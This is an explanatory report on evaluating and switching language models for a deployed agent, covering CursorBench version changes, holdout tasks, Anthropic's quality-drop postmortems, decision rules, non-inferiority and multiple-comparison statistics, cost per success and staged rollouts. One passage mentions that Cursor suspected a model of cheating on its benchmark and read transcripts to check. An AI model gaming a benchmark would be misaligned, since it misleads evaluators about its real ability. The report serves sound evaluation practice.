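| Gemini 4 Argon High | | | | 52.9 | 56.5 |

Cursor's Composer 2.5 scores 11 points higher than Composer 2 on version 3.1 of the suite, where Cursor (2026) lists both models. Comparing scores across versions would give the opposite ranking, because Composer 2 scored 61.3% on version 3.0 and Composer 2.5 scored 56.1% on version 3.2.

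No fixed adjustment converts one version's scores into another's. Cursor published scores for 26 model settings on both version 3.2 and version 4.0. All 26 scored lower on version 4.0, by 24.9 points on average, with drops ranging from 21.0 to 28.9 points. Differences this large can reverse close rankings. GPT-5.6 Sol High led Opus 5 Low by 0.7 points on version 3.2 but trailed it by 5.0 on version 4.0. Composer 2.5 led Opus 4.8 High by 4.8 points on version 3.1 but trailed it on version 3.2, which added new kinds of task.

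Even Cursor's small revision from version 4.0 to 4.1 changed scores by between −4.9 and +3.6 points. Sonnet 5.5 Extra High was just ahead of Gemini 4 Argon High on 4.0, but Argon High leads by 6.6 points on 4.1. The longer time limit may be part of the reason, since the highest effort setting gained more, or lost less, than the lowest for all eight models on both lists. But Cursor introduced new instruction-following tasks at the same time, and these could have had the same effect.

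The models may also have changed. On its Low setting, Gemini 4 Argon used 94,200 tokens per task on version 4.0 and 40,541 on 4.1, while the cost Cursor reported for it nearly doubled. A longer time limit wouldn't halve token use, so the model, its settings or the harness probably changed too.

Cursor handles much of this well by numbering its suite's versions, describing each change and rerunning many older models. But it doesn't publish scores on the tasks that versions share, which would show how much of each score change came from the new tasks.

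### Adding failures from production

A team can find tasks missing from its suite by examining failures in live use. hamel.dev's *How are evaluations used differently in CI/CD vs. monitoring production?* (2025) recommends grading a sample of live conversations, looking for new patterns of failure, and adding representative examples to the tests that run on every change. Anthropic suggests reading a sample of transcripts each week. Cursor also uses A/B test results to inform new evaluations, according to AI Engineer's (2026) summary of a talk by Lee Robinson.

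These tasks belong in a separate group because failures aren't a random sample of requests. If the shop's incumbent agent passes 160 of 200 tasks and the shop adds 20 requests that the agent always fails, the agent's score drops from 80% to 73% even though it is no worse. A separate group also lets the shop check whether a candidate fixes known faults, apart from its overall pass rate.

### Hidden tasks

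Engineers who revise a prompt after every run will eventually fit it to the suite. To detect this, the shop can hold out some tasks that nobody reads or tunes on, and run them only before a launch.

Suppose two months of prompt changes raise the score on 100 visible tasks from 80% to 90%, but raise the score on 100 hidden tasks only from 78% to 80%. It is better to compare the gains, 10 points and 2, than the final scores, because the hidden tasks may have been slightly harder from the start. The 8-point difference suggests overfitting, but its standard error is about 6 points if the prompt changes alter the result on 20% of tasks, so a holdout of this size can reveal only severe overfitting.

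A holdout also becomes less reliable as the team uses it to make choices. If the team tries twenty prompts and keeps the one that scores best on the hidden tasks, it has tuned on those tasks. It can then move them into the visible suite and draw a new holdout from recent requests, which also keeps the suite up to date.

Recent tasks can also reveal leaks. Cursor could have estimated how much Grok 4.5 gained from the leaked snapshot of Cursor's code by testing the model on tasks that were based on later code but as difficult as the older ones. Reading transcripts is another check. According to Anthropic, Cursor's team suspected cheating when Claude Fable 5 scored 72.9% on CursorBench 3.1, so they read the model's work on the hardest tasks and found that it had solved problems no earlier model had.

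### What Anthropic's evaluations missed

Twice in eight months, users noticed that Claude had got worse before Anthropic's evaluations detected it. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) reports that three infrastructure bugs intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's answers between August and early September 2025. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. The evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic then developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on its production systems.

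A suite that runs only before a launch can't catch a fault that appears afterwards. The shop could run 50 regression tasks a day through the same service its customers use. If a fault at the provider spoils 1% of model calls and the agent makes ten calls per task, the fault affects nearly 10% of attempts. If the agent recovers in half of those, its pass rate might fall from 99% to 94%. Detecting that fall takes about 210 attempts before the fault and 210 after it, so the shop would need roughly four days of results after the fault begins.

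The complaints about Claude Code in early 2026 came from the lower default effort, the context bug and the new line in the system prompt. Anthropic began investigating in early March but didn't resolve all three until 20 April. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like ordinary variation in feedback. Two unrelated experiments made the context bug harder to reproduce internally, and finding its cause took more than a week.

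Anthropic lowered the default effort after its tests correctly showed slightly worse results and much shorter waits, which the company judged a good trade. Users disagreed, and Anthropic restored the higher setting after about a month. More tasks of the same kind wouldn't have prevented the mistake, because the team had misjudged how much a small loss of quality mattered to users.

The new prompt line exposed a gap in coverage. Anthropic later found the 3% drop in one evaluation from a broader set. It doesn't say how many evaluations the set included, and with enough of them, one could fall by 3% by chance. But the drop appeared for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

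Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and removes lines one at a time to measure their effects. Changes that might make the model less capable also get a longer trial period, a broader suite and a gradual release. The company says specific, reproducible examples from users helped it find the faults.

Complaints reveal drops in quality less reliably when nobody is watching the agent. InfoQ (2026) quotes a user who said that a drop is obvious in a conversation but can stay hidden in an automated pipeline until several tasks later. A company that runs agents unattended therefore needs daily tests more than one whose customers will complain the same day.

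## When do the numbers justify switching models?

A team should set its rule for switching models before it runs the evaluation, because a team that decides what counts as a win after seeing the results can nearly always find one. If the candidate's pass rate only matches the current model's, its tone may still be better, or it may have done well on cancellations.

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes Spotify's rule for releasing product changes. Spotify releases a change only if at least one measure it hoped to raise has risen significantly and no measure has fallen significantly. For each protected measure, the data must also rule out a drop larger than a set margin, and the experiment must pass checks on its validity.

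The shop's rule for its suite might be:

- Limits: the candidate never refunds the wrong customer in 300 disputed-refund tasks, and it sends 95% of its replies within five seconds.
- Main measure: pass@1, weighted by each request type's share of traffic.
- Smallest worthwhile gain: 3 points.
- Unclear result: the shop keeps the incumbent.

The 3 points should come from the shop's costs:

smallest gain = (cost of switching / requests served + extra running cost per request) / value of one more success

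Suppose switching costs $15,000 in engineering and testing, the new model will serve 100,000 requests before the next switch, and each failure costs $5 in staff time and lost business. Switching then costs $0.15 per request. If both models cost the same to run, the new model must lower the failure rate by $0.15 / $5, or 3 percentage points, to break even. If it costs 5 cents more per request, it must lower the rate by 4 points. If it costs 30 cents less, switching breaks even when the new model's failure rate is 3 points higher.

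### Better, or not much worse

If the candidate costs as much as the incumbent or more, the shop has to show that the candidate performs better. Suppose that out of 1,000 tasks, the candidate passes 110 that the incumbent fails, and the incumbent passes 50 that the candidate fails. The candidate leads by 6 points, with a 95% interval of 3.5 to 8.5 by the paired formula. The whole interval is above the 3 points needed to cover the cost of switching, so the gain is very probably large enough. If the lead were 4 points with the same number of disagreements, the interval would run from 1.5 to 6.5, and the candidate would almost certainly be better, but perhaps not by enough. A cautious rule requires the whole interval to be above 3 points, while a looser one requires a measured gain of at least 3 points and an interval above zero. The shop should choose between these rules in advance.

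A cheaper model only has to be not much worse than the incumbent, which a team can check with a non-inferiority test. The team sets a margin before the run, then checks whether the confidence interval rules out a larger loss. Suppose the shop sets its margin at the break-even figure of 3 points. On 1,000 tasks, the cheaper candidate alone passes 55 and the incumbent alone passes 60. The candidate is 0.5 points behind, with a 95% interval from 2.6 points worse to 1.6 points better. That rules out a 3-point loss, so the shop can switch. With the same rates on 200 tasks, the interval would run from 5.2 points worse to 4.2 points better, and the result would be inconclusive.

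*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises basing the margin on something concrete, such as a service agreement, instead of picking a round number. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found that none had stated a margin in advance. The saving needs evidence too. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) credits a method with an efficiency gain only if its results are non-inferior and the interval for its use of some resource is entirely below its rival's.

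Verint's replacement of Claude 3 Haiku shows why the two tests should be kept separate. Casey and colleagues wrote a rule that eliminated any model with a "measurable decrease" in correctness. Google's Gemma 3 27B showed no such decrease, but Verint dropped it anyway because it couldn't confidently claim an improvement. Gemma's 90% interval ran from 4.8 points worse than Haiku to 6.0 better on Verint's own questions, and from 0.7 worse to 7.6 better on a public set. Gemma would have passed with a 5-point margin but not with a 3-point one.

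Losses within the allowed margin can also add up. If the shop switches models three times and each new model is 2 points worse than the last, every switch can pass a test that allows a 3-point loss, but the total loss is 6 points. The shop can guard against this by comparing each candidate with a fixed reference score as well as with the current model.

### How many limits to set

An average score can rise while the answers to some requests get worse. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) ran 900 benchmark questions 50 times each on three OpenAI models. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, scores rose by 1.9 to 7.3 points on all three benchmarks. But on 5.0% to 8.3% of the questions, the pass rate fell by at least 20 points and by more than chance would explain.

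The next upgrade, to GPT-5.6 Sol, lowered the score for following instructions by 3.9 points under strict grading, but by 0.04 points when the grader ignored small differences in format. A reader might not notice such differences, but software that expects an exact format could fail. The shop may therefore want separate limits on format errors and disputed refunds.

Every added limit makes it more likely that a good candidate will fail one by chance. If a good candidate has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent non-inferiority tests, it has only an 11% chance of passing them all. Schultzberg and colleagues correct for this by giving each test more data. With three limits and one main measure, an 80% chance of passing overall requires a 95% chance on each, which takes about two-thirds more tasks. The tests don't need a stricter significance level, because a bad candidate has to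 pass all of them. Most teams probably have enough tasks for only a few limits of this kind. For other measures, they can investigate if the candidate is significantly worse, without requiring proof that it isn't.

### Choosing among several candidates

A team that compares every pair of four equally good models runs six tests. If the tests were independent and each used the 5% level, the chance of at least one false difference would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. A simulation in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) gave a lower figure, 19%, because pairs that share a model tend to give related results.

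The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. In the simulation, it cut the false-positive rate to 4.2%. Another option is to test first whether any of the models differ, and compare pairs only if that test finds a difference. On real results from six small models, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and 3 did afterwards.

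With four candidates, the shop can run four tests, each comparing one candidate with the incumbent, instead of comparing every pair. Suppose the p-values are 0.010, 0.015, 0.040 and 0.300. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125, so only the first candidate passes. Holm's method gives the same protection but misses fewer good candidates. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 4, the next with 0.05 / 3 and so on, and stops at the first failure. Here the first two candidates pass.

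These corrections don't fix the winner's score, which is probably too high because the team picked it for being high. If five equally good models each have a standard error of 2.5 points and independent errors, the top scorer will look about 2.9 points better than it is, on average. That is almost the whole gain the shop decided to require. With ten models, the excess is 3.8 points. Models tested on the same tasks share some of their error, which makes the excess smaller. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the excess for five models falls from 2.9 points to 2.1.

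Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate this excess on public leaderboards in *SOTA or Luck?*. They draw thousands of smaller random sets of tasks from a benchmark, rank the models again on each set, and measure how far the winner's score on that set exceeds its score on the full benchmark. They then scale the average down to allow for the smaller sets. On SWE-bench Verified, the two tied leaders scored 79.2%, which they estimate is about 0.9 points too high. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Keeping a benchmark private doesn't remove this bias, because the bias comes from chance, not leaked answers.

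A team that acts only on good results can overestimate a candidate's gain even when it tests just one candidate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives an example that fits the shop. A candidate that is truly 3 points worse than the current model, measured with a standard error of 3 points, still has a 16% chance of scoring higher. When it does, its measured gain is on average 4.6 points too high.

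The cleanest remedy is to retest the winner and the incumbent on fresh tasks. The shop could use 200 tasks to choose among five candidates and another 200 for the final comparison. It doesn't need to correct the second result, because it makes only one comparison on those tasks. It should apply its 3-point rule to that result, whatever the first run showed.

### Finding the best model with few labels

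When experts have to grade the answers, the labels may cost more than the model runs. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) describes Select-LLM, a method that reduces the number of labels needed. Every candidate model first answers every question. An expert then gives the correct answer to the question on which the leading models disagree most, since a question they all answer the same way wouldn't help choose between them. Select-LLM uses that answer to update each model's chance of being the best, then selects the next question.

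Across 23 datasets, Select-LLM needed 15% to 82% fewer labels than the strongest alternative to find the best model every time. Stopping early can be risky, though. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, at the point where Select-LLM found the best model 70% of the time, its choice scored at least 14.4% below the best model in the worst 5% of trials. The figure for randomly chosen questions at that point was 2.4%. Select-LLM's figure fell to 2.2% once it found the best model 80% of the time.

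*Which LLM to pick?* (Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to requests that arrive one at a time. Its method decides whether to get a label for each request as it arrives, and needed up to 72% fewer labels. Both papers score answers by their similarity to a reference answer, so the reduction may differ for an agent that is graded by a judge or changes a database.

These methods suit a first round with many candidates. Because they pick questions on which the candidates differ unusually often, the shop would still need a random sample to find out whether the winner's lead is large enough to justify switching.

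### Cost and speed

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, divide the cost of an attempt by its chance of success to get the expected cost of one correct answer. The table below applies this to five entries from Cursor's current leaderboard, CursorBench 4.1, treating each score as a success rate. The last two columns add the cost of putting failures right:

expected cost per task = cost of attempt + (1 − success rate) × cost of a failure

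| Model and setting | Score | Cost per task | Cost per success | Expected cost if a failure costs $50 | If it costs $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 Low | 27.8% | $0.08 | $0.29 | $36 | $144 |
| Gemini 4 Neon Medium | 57.7% | $3.07 | $5.32 | $24 | $88 |
| Opus 5.5 High | 54.5% | $3.87 | $7.10 | $27 | $95 |
| Gemini 4 Neon Extra High | 65.4% | $10.67 | $16.31 | $28 | $80 |
| Fable 5.2 Max | 61.3% | $48.11 | $78.48 | $67 | $126 |

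Haiku has the lowest cost per success of all 53 entries on the leaderboard, but it fails almost three-quarters of the tasks. Choosing a model by this ratio means assuming that a team can keep making independent attempts and recognise success for free, but a shop's customer usually gets only one attempt.

The best choice depends on how much a failure costs. Of these five, Neon Medium is cheapest when a failure costs $50, and Neon Extra High is cheapest when it costs $200. Moving from Opus 5.5 High to Fable 5.2 Max adds $44.24 per task for 6.8 more successes in 100, or about $650 for each extra success. Neon Extra High scores higher than Fable for less than a quarter of the cost, so it is the better option even for a company that would pay that much. These comparisons describe Cursor's tasks, and the shop should calculate the same figures from its own.

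A low price per token doesn't guarantee a low cost per task. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), GPT-5-nano had the lowest token price but made the most calls and took the longest, averaging 144 minutes per task against 36 for Gemini 3 Flash. Failed runs can also use more tokens than completed ones. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), the median was 181,806 input tokens for failed runs and 81,510 for completed ones. A team should therefore include failed attempts in the average cost.

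Cost per success also doesn't show how consistently a model passes the same task. Li and colleagues ran a set of business tasks 20 times each. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per successful attempt, and GPT-6 Astra ranked eighth. When they instead divided each model's total cost by the number of tasks it passed all 20 times, Astra ranked second and Sol third.

Cursor's table has no timings, so teams have to measure speed themselves, preferably under normal load. Setting a maximum response time often works better than including speed in a combined score. At Verint, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was 7 to 10 points higher than Haiku's, but its median response time on the company's own questions was 1.89 seconds, compared with 1.06 for Haiku, and Verint eliminated Sonnet.

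### Releasing in stages

A candidate that passes the suite can still fail in production, so companies usually release it in steps:

| Stage | Who gets the candidate's replies | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline suite | Nobody | Differences of a few points on known kinds of request | New kinds of request and customers' reactions |
| Shadow run | Nobody | Crashes, delays and costs on current requests | Customers' reactions |
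| Small live share | About 5% of customers | Severe or common failures | Declines of a few points |
| A/B test | Half of customers | Changes in customers' outcomes | Rare faults and slow effects |
| Full release | Everyone | Rarer faults and long-term trends | Whether the model caused a trend |

In a shadow run, the candidate model receives copies of live requests but has no access to the live refund system, while the incumbent keeps answering customers. This can reveal effects of the serving system that an offline test under light load would miss. For example, *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (Wu and Xu, 2026) found that processing prompts in batches of 50 instead of one at a time changed the model's most likely next token for 1% of them.

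LiteLLM, which sells software for routing requests between models, offers shadow runs with a judge that doesn't know which model wrote which answer. In Lo's *Shadow Evaluations*, the company reports that its router "matched or beat" its existing model on 88.1% of 143 replies (95% interval about 82% to 92%). That figure combines ties with wins, and Lo doesn't give them separately in the text. The judge preferred the existing model on the other 11.9%, so if the router won outright on only 5%, it lost more than twice as often as it won. That may be acceptable for a cheaper model, but the shop should report wins, losses and ties separately and apply its margin to the difference between wins and losses.

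*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends giving a change 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours before going further. For the shop, 5% over 48 hours is about 33 requests. A fault that affects one request in ten would almost certainly appear in that sample, but one that affects one in a hundred would have only a 28% chance. A small company should therefore set a minimum number of requests for the trial instead of a number of hours. At 5% of traffic, the shop needs 18 days to reach 300 requests, which gives a 95% chance of seeing the rarer fault at least once.

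The A/B test then takes nearly a month if the shop wants to detect a 3-point rise in its resolution rate. After that, the shop can release the new model to everyone, perhaps leaving a few customers on the old one for comparison. The operators of a large conversational assistant, described in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026), expanded the rollout by region and language and kept the old system ready throughout.

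*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends restoring the whole configuration, not only the model, when reversing a switch. If the shop rewrote its prompt for the candidate, running the incumbent with the new prompt would be an untested combination.

### Automated checks at Dropbox

Dropbox runs part of this process automatically for Dash, its tool for searching a company's files and asking questions about them. New models, prompt edits and changes to the search settings all go through the same checks (Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia, 2025, *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale*).

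When an engineer at Dropbox proposes a change, the system runs about 150 chosen queries and returns judged results in under ten minutes. The queries include questions that have no answer in the files and questions in languages other than English. Dropbox sorts its measures into three groups. In the first, a missing source or citation blocks the change. In the second, breaching a numerical limit blocks it, such as a 95th-percentile response time above five seconds or a score below 0.85 for finding the right sources. The third group is scores for tone and formatting, which people track over time on a dashboard.

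After the engineer merges the change, the system repeats the queries and adds quick checks on speed and cost. Before release, it runs tests on larger and more varied datasets. In production, it scores a sample of live requests and alerts the team if quality drops, so the team can restore the previous version. Engineers also review 5–10% of the regression tests by hand for each release. Dropbox was surprised by how many faults came from prompt edits rather than model changes.

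With 150 queries, the first check can catch a broken feature but will usually miss a decline of a few points. Fixed limits also cause some false alarms. If a product truly gets 90% of queries right and the limit is 85%, a 150-query check will block about 3% of harmless changes. Dropbox doesn't publish how often its checks block good changes or miss bad ones.

### When the incumbent is about to disappear

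Once a provider retires a model, its users can no longer choose to keep it. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied changes to public software projects that used retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% of the switches came after the shutdown date, and only 4.5% of the matched changes mentioned an evaluation or regression suite. Companies with private code may be better prepared, but some of the failures would be easy to miss anywhere. For example, one app handled the error from its retired model by telling every user that their dog was a golden retriever.

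Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before shutting down a model. If the shop spends a week each on the suite and the shadow run, 18 days on the small live share and nearly a month on the A/B test, it will use almost all of that time, so it should test possible replacements before any notice arrives. It also can't return to the old model after the shutdown date, so it needs a second tested model to fall back on.

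The shop also drops the smallest worthwhile gain from its decision rule, since it has to pay for a switch anyway, but keeps its limits. Verint made its final choice this way. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the most correct answers of the five finalists, but Verint preferred Qwen3-32B because it was cheaper than the other finalists and available in every region Verint needed.
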